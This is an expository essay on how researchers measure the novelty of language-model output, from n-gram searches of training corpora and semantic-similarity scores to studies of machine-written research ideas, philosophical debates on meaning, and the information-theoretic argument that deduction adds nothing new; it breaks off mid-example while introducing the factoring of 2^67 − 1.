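The percentage of new n-grams never falls as n grows, because any sequence that contains a new sequence is itself new. The same sentence is mostly old at n = 2 and entirely new at n = 6, so a novelty figure means little without the value of n. If the model had wrongly answered "three hours", all the bigrams and trigrams in the sentence would have been old, and only one of its six 4-grams would have been new. The false sentence would score as less novel than the true one because the count depends only on which words are adjacent.

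### Searching trillions of tokens

A table of every n-gram in a real corpus quickly becomes too large. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the table of 5-grams alone would fill 28 terabytes, according to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). Their search engine instead uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. To find "an", the program opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. The two matches, "ana" and "anana", are next to each other, so they are easy to count. Each step halves the list, so searching five trillion positions takes only a little over 40 steps.

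*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this search to whole chatbot answers, taking about 4.5 seconds for each. It covers the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. In a story the model wrote in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. A match does not show that the document caused the output, since the model might have written such an ordinary phrase without it.

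### How much models copy

*How much do language models copy from their training data* (McCoy et al., 2021) compared text from three small models trained on Wikipedia, and from the larger GPT-2, with human writing. Each model continued 1,000 passages that were not in its training set, and the human baseline was the original continuation. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Nearly all sequences longer than about six words were new, and the models' text had a larger share of new ones than the human text. Yet GPT-2 occasionally reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. Repetition in the training data is a likely cause of such copying. The Wikipedia data included 159 formulaic articles about a rowing race, and all three models trained on it produced the same 100-word sequence, which occurred 56 times in training.

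In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found the reverse pattern in Pythia, a family of open models trained on 334 billion tokens. In the largest model's text, 8% of bigrams and 93% of 10-grams were new, compared with 5% and 98% in human text. They suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. The choice of human baseline may matter too. A quarter of the documents held out from Pythia's training shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training corpus, so Merrill and colleagues instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was complete. McCoy and colleagues used held-out text, and any duplicates in it would have made the human writers look less original.

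Merrill and colleagues also found that larger models copied more, and that sampling settings had a large effect on novelty. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut the share of 10-grams that were new from 93% to 71%.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, extended these measurements to OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, and about 6 trillion tokens of its training data. They also tested two smaller models. They focused on matches of at least 50 tokens, because shorter ones can arise by chance. Fewer than 1% of outputs contained such a match when the prompt was an everyday sentence, compared with 9% to 14% when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the figure for OLMo 3 was 41%, and most of the long matches they inspected were code or coding exercises. All three were base models, and posttraining could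 change these rates in either direction.

The everyday sentences in that experiment also show how much novelty depends on the corpus used for comparison. Volunteers had written them for a public collection, and the researchers removed any that already occurred in the training data. Of 2,000 English sentences, 826 appeared whole in OLMo 3's corpus, but only 358 did in a smaller corpus of openly licensed text. At least 468 sentences therefore appeared in OLMo 3's corpus but were new relative to the smaller one.

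### New structures from familiar pieces

A model could produce new word sequences by inserting different words into stored sentence frames. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out how the phrases of a sentence fit together, and compared these structures, without the words, to those in the training data. "The dog chased the cat" and "the clerk sold the ticket" have the same structure. For one of the Wikipedia models, 74% of sentences had an overall structure not found in any training sentence, compared with 76% for human text. For GPT-2, the figure was 64%, compared with 61% for its human baseline.

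This shows that the models did more than fill in complete frames from memory. But the standard is easy to meet, because changing any one of the many parts of a long sentence gives it a new structure. The models did less well on smaller units. Among pairs of words in a grammatical relation, such as "dog" as the subject of "chased", 13% were new in the human Wikipedia text, compared with only 7% to 8% in the models' text.

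GPT-2's invented words give more direct evidence of a general rule. It wrote "LHAWs" as the plural of "LHAW", a term that appeared in its prompt but not in its training data, so it had no memorized plural to copy. About 96% of its new words were well formed, though it made some errors, such as "752th" for "752nd". It was less reliable about meaning. For example, it gave the weight of one device as 1,240 pounds or 735 kilograms, but 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms.

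In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for short sequences of labels that recur across many texts, which they call templates. One template (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun) fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". On average, 95% of models' film-review summaries contained a template six labels long, compared with 38% of the human texts. About three quarters of the templates in the output of an early OLMo model were among the most common label sequences in a sample of its pretraining data. A sentence can therefore have a new overall structure and still consist largely of stock segments.

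Shaib and colleagues also found altered copies that an exact search misses. Given the start of a passage about industrial rents, OLMo reproduced the next sentences with different prices. In another passage it replaced "shy, redundant" with "timid, recursive".

*More Aligned, Less Diverse* (2026) found that human news writing uses a wider variety of grammatical constructions than text from either older or newer models. McCoy and colleagues point out that variety is different from novelty. A model that copied a thousand different sentences from its training data would produce varied text, but none of it would be new.

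### Searching without the corpus

All the exact tests so far used open models, because leading developers do not publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 for openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed the least.

Researchers without access to a model's training data can search public web text instead. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models with 10 terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. The median for people doing similar writing tasks was zero, although a few human film reviewers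 had plagiarised heavily. Some overlap comes from stock phrases rather than memory, so the researchers also had models write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. These figures are lower bounds, because the web text stopped in March 2022 and contained no private material.

### From a new string to a new output

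People often take a failed search as proof of originality. Their argument has two premises:

1. The corpus does not contain this string.
2. If the corpus does not contain a string, an output consisting of that string is new.

The conclusion is that the output is new. If "new" means new in form, the second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion only repeats the search result. People who use the argument usually want to conclude that the output has new content or shows originality, which requires a much stronger second premise.

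A random string almost always meets the first premise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences. A corpus of 6 trillion tokens contains at most 6 trillion of them, so the chance that a random sequence appears in the corpus is below one in 10^34. The string is new, but it has no content and nobody would call it original.

A paraphrase also meets the first premise. "You will need two hours to get from A to B by train" appears nowhere in the three-sentence corpus, but the first sentence already contains all of its information. Passing the test is even easier with computer code, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after such renaming, OLMoTrace was ineffective at tracing snippets longer than 15 tokens to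 their source.

A familiar sentence used to new effect does not satisfy the first premise, but the output may still be original. One short story contains the phrase "knowing that he wouldn't", which is made of very common word sequences. A professional writer who read it in context judged it creative because of its blunt insight into a character's mind. A search for the words cannot detect this originality, which comes from where the author put them.

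That example comes from *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well n-gram novelty predicts expert judgements of creativity. The study used 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 more that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote from summaries of those passages. A smaller follow-up added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions, judging whether each expression made sense on its own, whether it fitted its context and whether it was unusual or original. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests.

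Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty with the infini-gram engine. For each word, the engine finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and checks how often that word comes next. An expression scores highly if its words rarely follow those runs. A score one standard deviation higher went with roughly double the odds that a writer would judge the expression creative. But in about 91% of the annotations of expressions in the top quarter for novelty, the writer did not judge the expression creative. About a quarter of the expressions that writers judged creative scored below average for novelty.

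The 91% figure partly reflects how rare creative expressions are, since annotators judged only 7% of all expressions novel. N-gram novelty is therefore related to creativity, but far too weakly to serve as a measure of it. In the open models' text, expressions with higher novelty scores were also less likely to fit their context, but human text did not show this pattern. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", for example, scored highly but did not fit. The odds that a writer would find an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors. This is weak evidence about the best current systems, because the study used only five passages from each model and stronger models have since become available.

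### Combining originality with quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, try to correct for nonsense by scoring originality and quality together. Originality, o, is the share of n-grams absent from the training corpus. Quality, q, is a rating between 0 and 1 from another language model, GPT-4o, whose ratings agreed moderately well with those of people. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

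novelty = 2oq / (o + q).

Suppose a model writes a twelve-word line of poetry. The line has eight 5-grams, and six of them are absent from the corpus, so o = 0.75. If the line is clumsy and gets q = 0.25, its score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.375, below the ordinary average of 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so strange wording cannot make up for poor quality. An excellent line copied word for word has o = 0 and scores zero, as does an original line with q = 0.

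In the experiments, raising the temperature made outputs more original and at first increased the combined score for originality and quality, until falling quality outweighed the gain. With n = 5, a posttrained version of OLMo scored 0.59 on lines of poetry, compared with 0.36 for the human-written examples. On problems that called for improvised uses of everyday objects, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.73 for the human-written examples.

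Posttraining also made OLMo's wording more original on all three of the study's tasks. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), which scores a text by how little of it one could piece together from web snippets, had reported that posttraining made models less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they searched the model's own training corpus, while the earlier study searched a large collection of web text.

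The harmonic mean handles the random string but not the other two cases. A familiar sentence used brilliantly has no new n-grams, so it scores zero. A fluent paraphrase of someone else's idea can score highly on both originality and quality. To detect the paraphrase, a search has to compare meanings instead of exact words, as *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) does.

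## New content and new meaning

Semantic novelty (new content) is harder to test for than new wording because it requires deciding when two texts mean the same thing. Researchers have tried measuring how similar two texts are in meaning and checking whether one entails the other. Whether content counts as new depends on the method and on how much text is treated as one unit. Some philosophers also doubt that a language model's output states anything.

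### Measuring distance from the corpus

*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, by Philipp Davydov and colleagues, compares texts by their embeddings. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the nearest document d in the corpus C:

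novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))],

where φ turns a text into its embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the output was at (3, 4), and the corpus held documents at (4, 3) and (0, 5). The cosines are 0.96 and 0.8, so the distances are 0.04 and 0.2, and the novelty is 0.04. Because only the nearest document counts, an output that takes half its content from each of two documents can score as more novel than a paraphrase of either.

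Davydov and colleagues apply this idea in three stages. First, they cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens and retrieve the 100 passages whose embeddings are nearest to the output's. To rerank these passages, they cut the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, compare each piece with the passages using a slower, more precise model, and keep the highest similarity. Finally, they calibrate the scores, because even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus shows some similarity to it, which varies with length and subject. They divide each score by the median for held-out human text of the same kind. A calibrated score of 1 means that the output is about as close to the corpus as human writing is, and higher scores mean less novelty.

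The researchers tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data. When the models continued the openings of Reddit posts and scientific papers, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 was slightly less novel. With no opening to continue, both produced text closer to the corpus. In n-gram searches, nearly all sequences longer than about ten words are new, but the researchers found resemblances in passages of hundreds of tokens. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than tests of wording had suggested. A resemblance is weaker evidence of reuse than an exact match, though, since two passages may be similar only because they cover the same subject.

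Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, generally made outputs more novel, most clearly for SmolLM2. But Davydov and colleagues searched only the pretraining data. When asked how many people were in its family, a tuned model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52, which counts as very novel, although the researchers acknowledge that tuning teaches such replies. It is probably a stock answer when compared with all the training data, including the tuning examples.

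Scores for single outputs can also be erratic. One problem was to find how long a car at half of 60 miles per hour takes to cover 480 miles. The base and tuned versions of the larger SmolLM2 model both halved 60 and divided 480 by 30, in almost the same words. Yet the base version's answer scored 1.31 and the tuned version's 0.73, on opposite sides of the human baseline. Davydov and colleagues recommend using the scores to describe many outputs together, not to judge one. A human judge compared 149 pairs of answers from these two versions and agreed with the measure 83% of the time about which answer was more novel or creative.

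### Nonsense, negations and theorems

Nonsense is far from every sensible document, so it scores high on a measure of novelty based on distance. Davydov and colleagues therefore restricted part of their analysis to correct solutions to school mathematics problems and correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Open-ended text has no answer key, so they read 50 unprompted outputs from each SmolLM2 model, removed up to eight incoherent ones, and found the same trends.

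A filter of this kind can still let doubtful claims through. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. The base model answered that swallowing gum is not harmful and received a novelty score of 4.88. The tuned model warned that gum can cause a blockage and received 0.51, a much better score. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the warning is hard to reconcile with the reference answer.

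Negation causes the opposite error. "The train from A to C stops at B" and "The train from A to C does not stop at B" contradict each other, but embeddings tend to place them close together because they share a subject and most of their words. If the corpus contains only the first sentence and the timetable has since changed, the second sentence gives new information, yet a distance measure may classify it as a paraphrase. Davydov and colleagues did not test negated sentences.

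A new theorem in familiar vocabulary can be just as hard to detect. In 1890, Percy Heawood proved that five colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four are enough. The two statements differ by one word, so their embeddings would probably be very close. Even a perfect comparison of statements would not detect the new content, which was the proof, because mathematicians had been stating the four-colour claim as a conjecture since the nineteenth century.

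The sentence about the five-hour train journey raises both difficulties. It shares its subject with the two railway documents, so it would probably score as fairly close to them. If the model wrongly output "six hours", the score would hardly change.

An alternative is to test for entailment. In the everyday sense that these tests use, one text entails another if a person who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other. This test distinguishes a sentence from its negation, and five hours from six. Neither railway document alone entails the five-hour figure, but the two together do, so whether the figure counts as new depends on whether the test allows documents to be combined.

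### How finely content is divided

Suppose the model outputs a longer answer: "A to B takes two hours and B to C takes three, so with no wait A to C takes five." If the unit is a single idea, such as a place or a duration, the answer may contain nothing new. If the unit is a claim, the first two claims are old and the third is new. If the unit is the whole answer, it is new because no document contains all three claims, and it would still be new if each claim appeared in a separate document. More of an output counts as new when the unit is larger, just as it does with longer n-grams.

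Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, argue that the right unit for research proposals is the claim, since even very original papers are not original in every part. Their system, ClaimNov, uses a language model to extract up to four claims from a proposal and to rate, from 1 to 5, how fully each of the most similar earlier claims covers each one. It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest as e₁, e₂, and so on, and computes

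coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

The claim's novelty is one minus its coverage. If one of ten earlier claims fully covers the new claim and the other nine are unrelated to it, the coverage is about 0.5, so the claim gets a novelty of about 0.5 even though somebody has already published it. Under Davydov and colleagues' definition, which counts only the nearest match, its novelty would be close to zero. In ClaimNov, a stronger language model makes the final decision after reading the claims alongside their closest matches.

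The choice of unit affected which proposals were kept. Liu and colleagues took 100 proposals they had reason to think were new and added one earlier paper's contribution to each. ClaimNov kept 91 of them, while the strongest existing check, which can only accept or reject a whole proposal, kept 76.

### Are machine-written research ideas new?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large comparison of research ideas from models and from experts. Forty-nine natural-language processing researchers each wrote a proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics. Another program put all the proposals into the same style, so that the writing would not reveal their source. On a ten-point scale, 79 expert reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

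Reviewers judged novelty mainly against what they knew, and they often disagreed. When the researchers split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% for guessing. The human ideas were probably not the experts' best, as 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs for the study. Of the 4,000 ideas the model first generated on each topic, only about 200 were not near-duplicates of others.

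Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, and 14 examples that earlier papers had showcased. The experts gave a score of 5 if the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if a large part of it came from two or three papers without credit. Twelve documents, or 24%, received one of these scores and kept it after the source papers' authors had checked the claim. The figure rises to 36% if it includes claims that could not be checked because no source author could be reached.

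One of the 12, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was an example from the 2024 study. Its method matched, step by step, the method in a 2023 paper on measuring how confident language models are, but it called that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". A search for matching words would miss the similarity, and the expert reviewers in the original study had missed it too.

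Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals. When they showed a model both a proposal and its source, it recognised the copying about 89% of the time. The rate was lower when the model had to search the literature for the source itself, at 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 proposals they tested.

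The 24% figure may be too low, because experts had limited time to search, or too high, because they had been told to expect plagiarism. Source authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more. The study included no human proposals, so it can't establish whether models borrow more than people do, but it does show that a high novelty rating is weak evidence of new content unless somebody has looked for earlier versions. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts gave plans in some fields an average of 4 out of 5 for novelty, but nobody checked for overlap, so the same doubt applies.

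In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 human ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and could not substantially change the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Source of idea | Novelty before | Novelty after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
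|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Language model | 5.78 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The model's lead in novelty disappeared, leaving no statistically significant difference. Effectiveness scores can drop because an experiment fails, but the core of each method stayed the same, so the fall in novelty reflects a change in how reviewers judged it once they had more information. Both of these studies, and Gupta and Pruthi's new proposals, used a model from 2024, so they are more useful for learning how to test for novelty than for judging what current models can do.

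Later work has tried to automate the search for earlier versions of an idea. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares an idea with the ten most relevant papers by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. The method was 81% accurate, but it was tested on only 32 ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had judged. The models' reasons were much like the experts', but their verdicts often differed.

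Liu and colleagues reworded 95 published papers into 380 proposals that shared almost no six-word sequences with the originals. When the original was among the papers available for comparison, ClaimNov rejected 97% of the reworded proposals. To find new ideas, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 proposals from 30 papers and compared the proposals with research that appeared after the model's training data ended. In 407 proposals, at least one contribution matched a later paper and none matched the earlier papers checked.

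This is better evidence of new content than a reviewer's impression, because the model could not have copied papers that did not yet exist. The evidence is limited, though, because another language model did the matching and checked each proposal against only the eight nearest earlier papers. The later papers also cited the starting papers given to the first model, so some of the matches may be obvious next steps.

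### Do new sentences carry meaning of their own?

All these measures require an output to have content that can be compared. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already thought. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), call their version of this view bibliotechnism. It holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their outputs must derive from human writing. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning. The same word on a photocopy has derivative meaning because it is causally connected to the biographer's word, even if the wind blew the page into the copier.

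New text is a problem for this view because there is no original sentence to copy. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks words at random from a corpus. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like one the wind had formed in sand. They then consider a program that swaps the names in a human sentence. It might turn the Shakespeare sentence into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from human text.

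Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve a broader property, intelligibility. A model trained on text that people can understand produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. New sentences can therefore have derivative meaning, even when their content is also new. For example, a program that swaps names is far too simple to have beliefs, but it can produce the claim that Plato was born in 1564 even if its corpus doesn't contain that claim. Such a program differs from a library, which contains only the claims in its books.

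Lederman and Mahowald then raise what they call the novel reference problem, which this defence does not solve. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, became paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training data, so the name cannot have inherited that reference from the data. A stronger case is a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, since those parts did not exist before.

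A bibliotechnist might trace the reference to some other human intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources:

- The people who rated responses during posttraining might supply it, but base models can probably invent names too.
- The model's creators might have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another built it to calculate sentence probabilities.
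- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- Readers might supply the meaning, which Lederman and Mahowald find the most promising answer. It needs some way to exclude sentences written by the wind, or a frog whose croak before wet weather happens to sound like "rain".

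The problem disappears if models have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, on this theory, there is some evidence that language models have them, and that having them would not require consciousness. Alternatively, one could accept that most model text has derivative meaning but deny that the invented names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this answer, and the bibliotechnist gives up little by accepting it, because few outputs depend on such names.

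Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject derivative meaning as well. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. To support the first claim, they imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else would naturally take her to mean the baseball bat, but what she said is false because she meant the animal. To support the second, they point out that a model learns only to predict tokens, and that "bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

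The point about numbers is true of the input, where both uses of "bat" have the same numbers. But later layers of the network adjust each word's numbers according to the words around it, so the two uses can end up with different numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a difference between two lists of numbers does not make either list about an animal.

Another reply is that reference depends more on a speaker's community than on the speaker's mind. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who has read only one claim about the mathematician Peano, a false one. She can still refer to him because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A model trained on those people's writing might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears "Napoleon"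 and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also challenge the comparison with photocopiers. Suppose a community wrote the same sentences as English speakers but meant very different things by them. A model trained on its writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of the two communities' pages, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. The example therefore shows that the model does not detect what the words mean, but a photocopier can make meaningful copies without detecting meaning either. A stronger objection is that a language model assembles a sentence that no author intended, while a photocopier leaves the author's sentence intact.

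Even if outputs have no literal meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from them. A reader treats the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so gives it what they call ersatz meaning. On this view, testing for semantic novelty means comparing the meaning readers would give an output with what people have already written. The five-hour sentence would have no literal meaning, but a traveller could still use it to plan a journey.

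## Whether reasoning from known premises can yield anything new

The two railway documents together entail the five-hour figure. Concluding that the figure is therefore not new assumes that whatever follows from known premises is already known. That principle would mean that every theorem was known as soon as its axioms were. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and some people now use a version of it from information theory to argue that a language model can add nothing to its training corpus.

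### The puzzle about deduction

A deduction is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934), the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described what they called the paradox of inference. An inference seems invalid if its conclusion goes beyond the premises, but useless if the premises already contain the conclusion, because it then yields nothing new. It therefore seems that no inference can be both valid and useful, yet mathematicians produce such inferences all the time.

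Ducheyne and McCaskey recount that critics in the late eighteenth century increasingly charged the syllogism with begging the question, because nobody can know its general premise without already knowing its conclusion. John Stuart Mill accepted the charge in *A System of Logic* (1843). One of his examples was the argument that the Duke of Wellington, who was then still alive, is mortal because all men are mortal and the Duke is a man. Anyone who doubts that the Duke is mortal has no right to be sure that all men are. Mill concluded that the real inference happens earlier, when people see that many others have died and expect the next person to die too. In his view, the general premise is a record of that inference, and the syllogism only applies the record to a particular case.

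Mill's answer works best when the premises summarise observations of the same kind as the conclusion. It works less well for the train journey. If one person times the train from A to B and another times it from B to C, a reader can have excellent grounds for believing both figures without ever having considered the journey from A to C.

The logician Gottlob Frege thought that the truths of arithmetic follow from logic and definitions alone, and that proving them still extends our knowledge. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he wrote that definitions contain their consequences as seeds contain plants, not as a house contains its beams. Unlike the beams, the plant cannot be seen by looking at what contains it.

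The philosopher Carl Hempel held in a 1945 article that a theorem states nothing objectively new beyond its postulates, though it may be "psychologically new" to people who had not noticed that the postulates implied it.

### How much a deduction adds

Hempel's position has a mathematical counterpart. In 1953, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed a theory in which a statement's information depends on the possibilities it rules out. Measured in bits, the information is −log₂ of the statement's probability. Suppose a train is equally likely to leave from any of four platforms. "It leaves from platform 1 or 2" has a probability of one half and carries 1 bit. Adding "it does not leave from platform 1" leaves only platform 2, so the two premises together carry 2 bits. The conclusion, "it leaves from platform 2", also carries 2 bits, so it adds nothing to the premises. In this theory,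 no valid deduction adds information, because its conclusion cannot rule out a possibility that the premises leave open.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this result a "scandal of deduction", because it makes it hard to explain why anyone does logic or mathematics. His solution, published in 1973, distinguishes two kinds of information. Deduction never increases depth information, the kind that Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured, but no general procedure can compute it in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Surface information is computable, and it grows when a proof introduces new individuals into the argument, much as a geometer may need to draw an extra line to prove a theorem about a triangle.

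Hintikka's distinction explains how only some deductions can be informative. In propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", surface and depth information coincide, so every inference is completely uninformative. Hintikka accepted this because a mechanical procedure can settle any question in propositional logic. The procedure is to list every combination of true and false for the simple statements involved and check whether the conclusion is true wherever all the premises are.

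D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, reply that such a procedure is often useless in practice. Ten simple statements give 1,024 combinations of true and false, but 300 give about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods are fast in many cases, but according to a widely accepted conjecture in computer science, no method is fast in every case. If the conjecture is right, even a machine that never overlooks anything would run out of time in some cases, so human inattention is not the only reason it is hard to see what premises imply.

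D'Agostino and Floridi then propose a way to tell informative deductions from trivial ones. If a traveller took either the morning or the evening train, and did not take the morning train, one can conclude directly that the traveller took the evening train. Now suppose instead that the traveller took one of the two trains, that the morning train stops at B, and that the evening train does too. To conclude that the traveller passed through B, one has to imagine that it was the morning train, see what follows, and then do the same for the evening train. Each supposition goes beyond the premises, which leave open which train it was. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary suppositions virtual information. A deduction that needs none is uninformative in their strict sense. Other deductions are more informative the more deeply they have to nest one supposition inside another.

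This account explains how some conclusions can be deeper than others, and a computer can quickly check deductions that contain no virtual information. But a deduction's length matters too. On this account, a chain of a thousand direct steps is uninformative because it contains no virtual information, even though its conclusion might surprise everyone who accepted the premises. The five-hour figure is shallow by either measure, since deriving it takes one addition and no suppositions.

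### The argument from information theory

The modern version of the puzzle puts a training corpus in place of the premises:

1. A model's output is a function of its training corpus, the prompt and some random numbers.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
3. An output that adds no information about the world tells us nothing new.

It follows that a model's outputs tell us nothing new.

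The second premise is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data and Y the output. The mutual information between X and W is

I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X),

where H(W) is the uncertainty about W in bits, and H(W | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after one learns X. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Suppose a train was equally likely to leave from platform 1 or platform 2, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A clerk's note of the platform is right 90% of the time. Reading it reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the note carries 0.53 bits of information about the platform. Someone then copies the note and miscopies the platform 10% of the time. The copy is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A perfect copyist would preserve all 0.53 bits, but nobody working from the note alone can produce a document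 that carries more information about the platform.

The information that X and Y together carry about W equals what X carries plus whatever Y adds once X is known. Y adds nothing, because it depends on W only through X. The pair therefore carries only as much as X does, and since Y cannot carry more than the pair, it cannot carry more than X. Random numbers do not change this, because they have no connection to W.

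The inequality does set a limit. A model with no source of news after its training data ends cannot know who won a later election. It can only make the best prediction its data allow. If it guesses the winner by luck, the output is true but gives a reader no reason to believe it.

The third premise is much weaker, because the inequality compares the output with the whole corpus, which no user has read. The traveller who has seen neither railway document still learns something from the model's answer. The inequality only implies that the traveller could have learned at least as much from the documents.

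Even a person who had read everything might learn something from the output. H(W | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader, who instantly works out every consequence of X. Real readers can't do that, so they may learn a lot from an output that gives the ideal reader no new information.

The first premise is true of a model that only continues text, but it fails once a model can act. If a model runs an experiment and receives the measurement, its next output depends on the world through that measurement as well as through the corpus. The measurement can be new even to an ideal reader. An ideal reader would not need a program that checks proofs, because the proof and the rules of logic already determine the program's verdict. Other readers can use the verdict to tell proofs from failed attempts, as they can with the computer-checked proofs that AI systems have recently produced.

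Counting every tool result and measurement as part of the data would repair the first premise. But the argument would then show only that a model's outputs contain no more information about the world than the model has been exposed to, which is also true of a human scientist.

### Factoring 2^67 − 1

One number shows how far an ideal reader can be from a real one. In 1644, the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents p for which he believed that 2^p − 1 was prime. The list included 67, which gives

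2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

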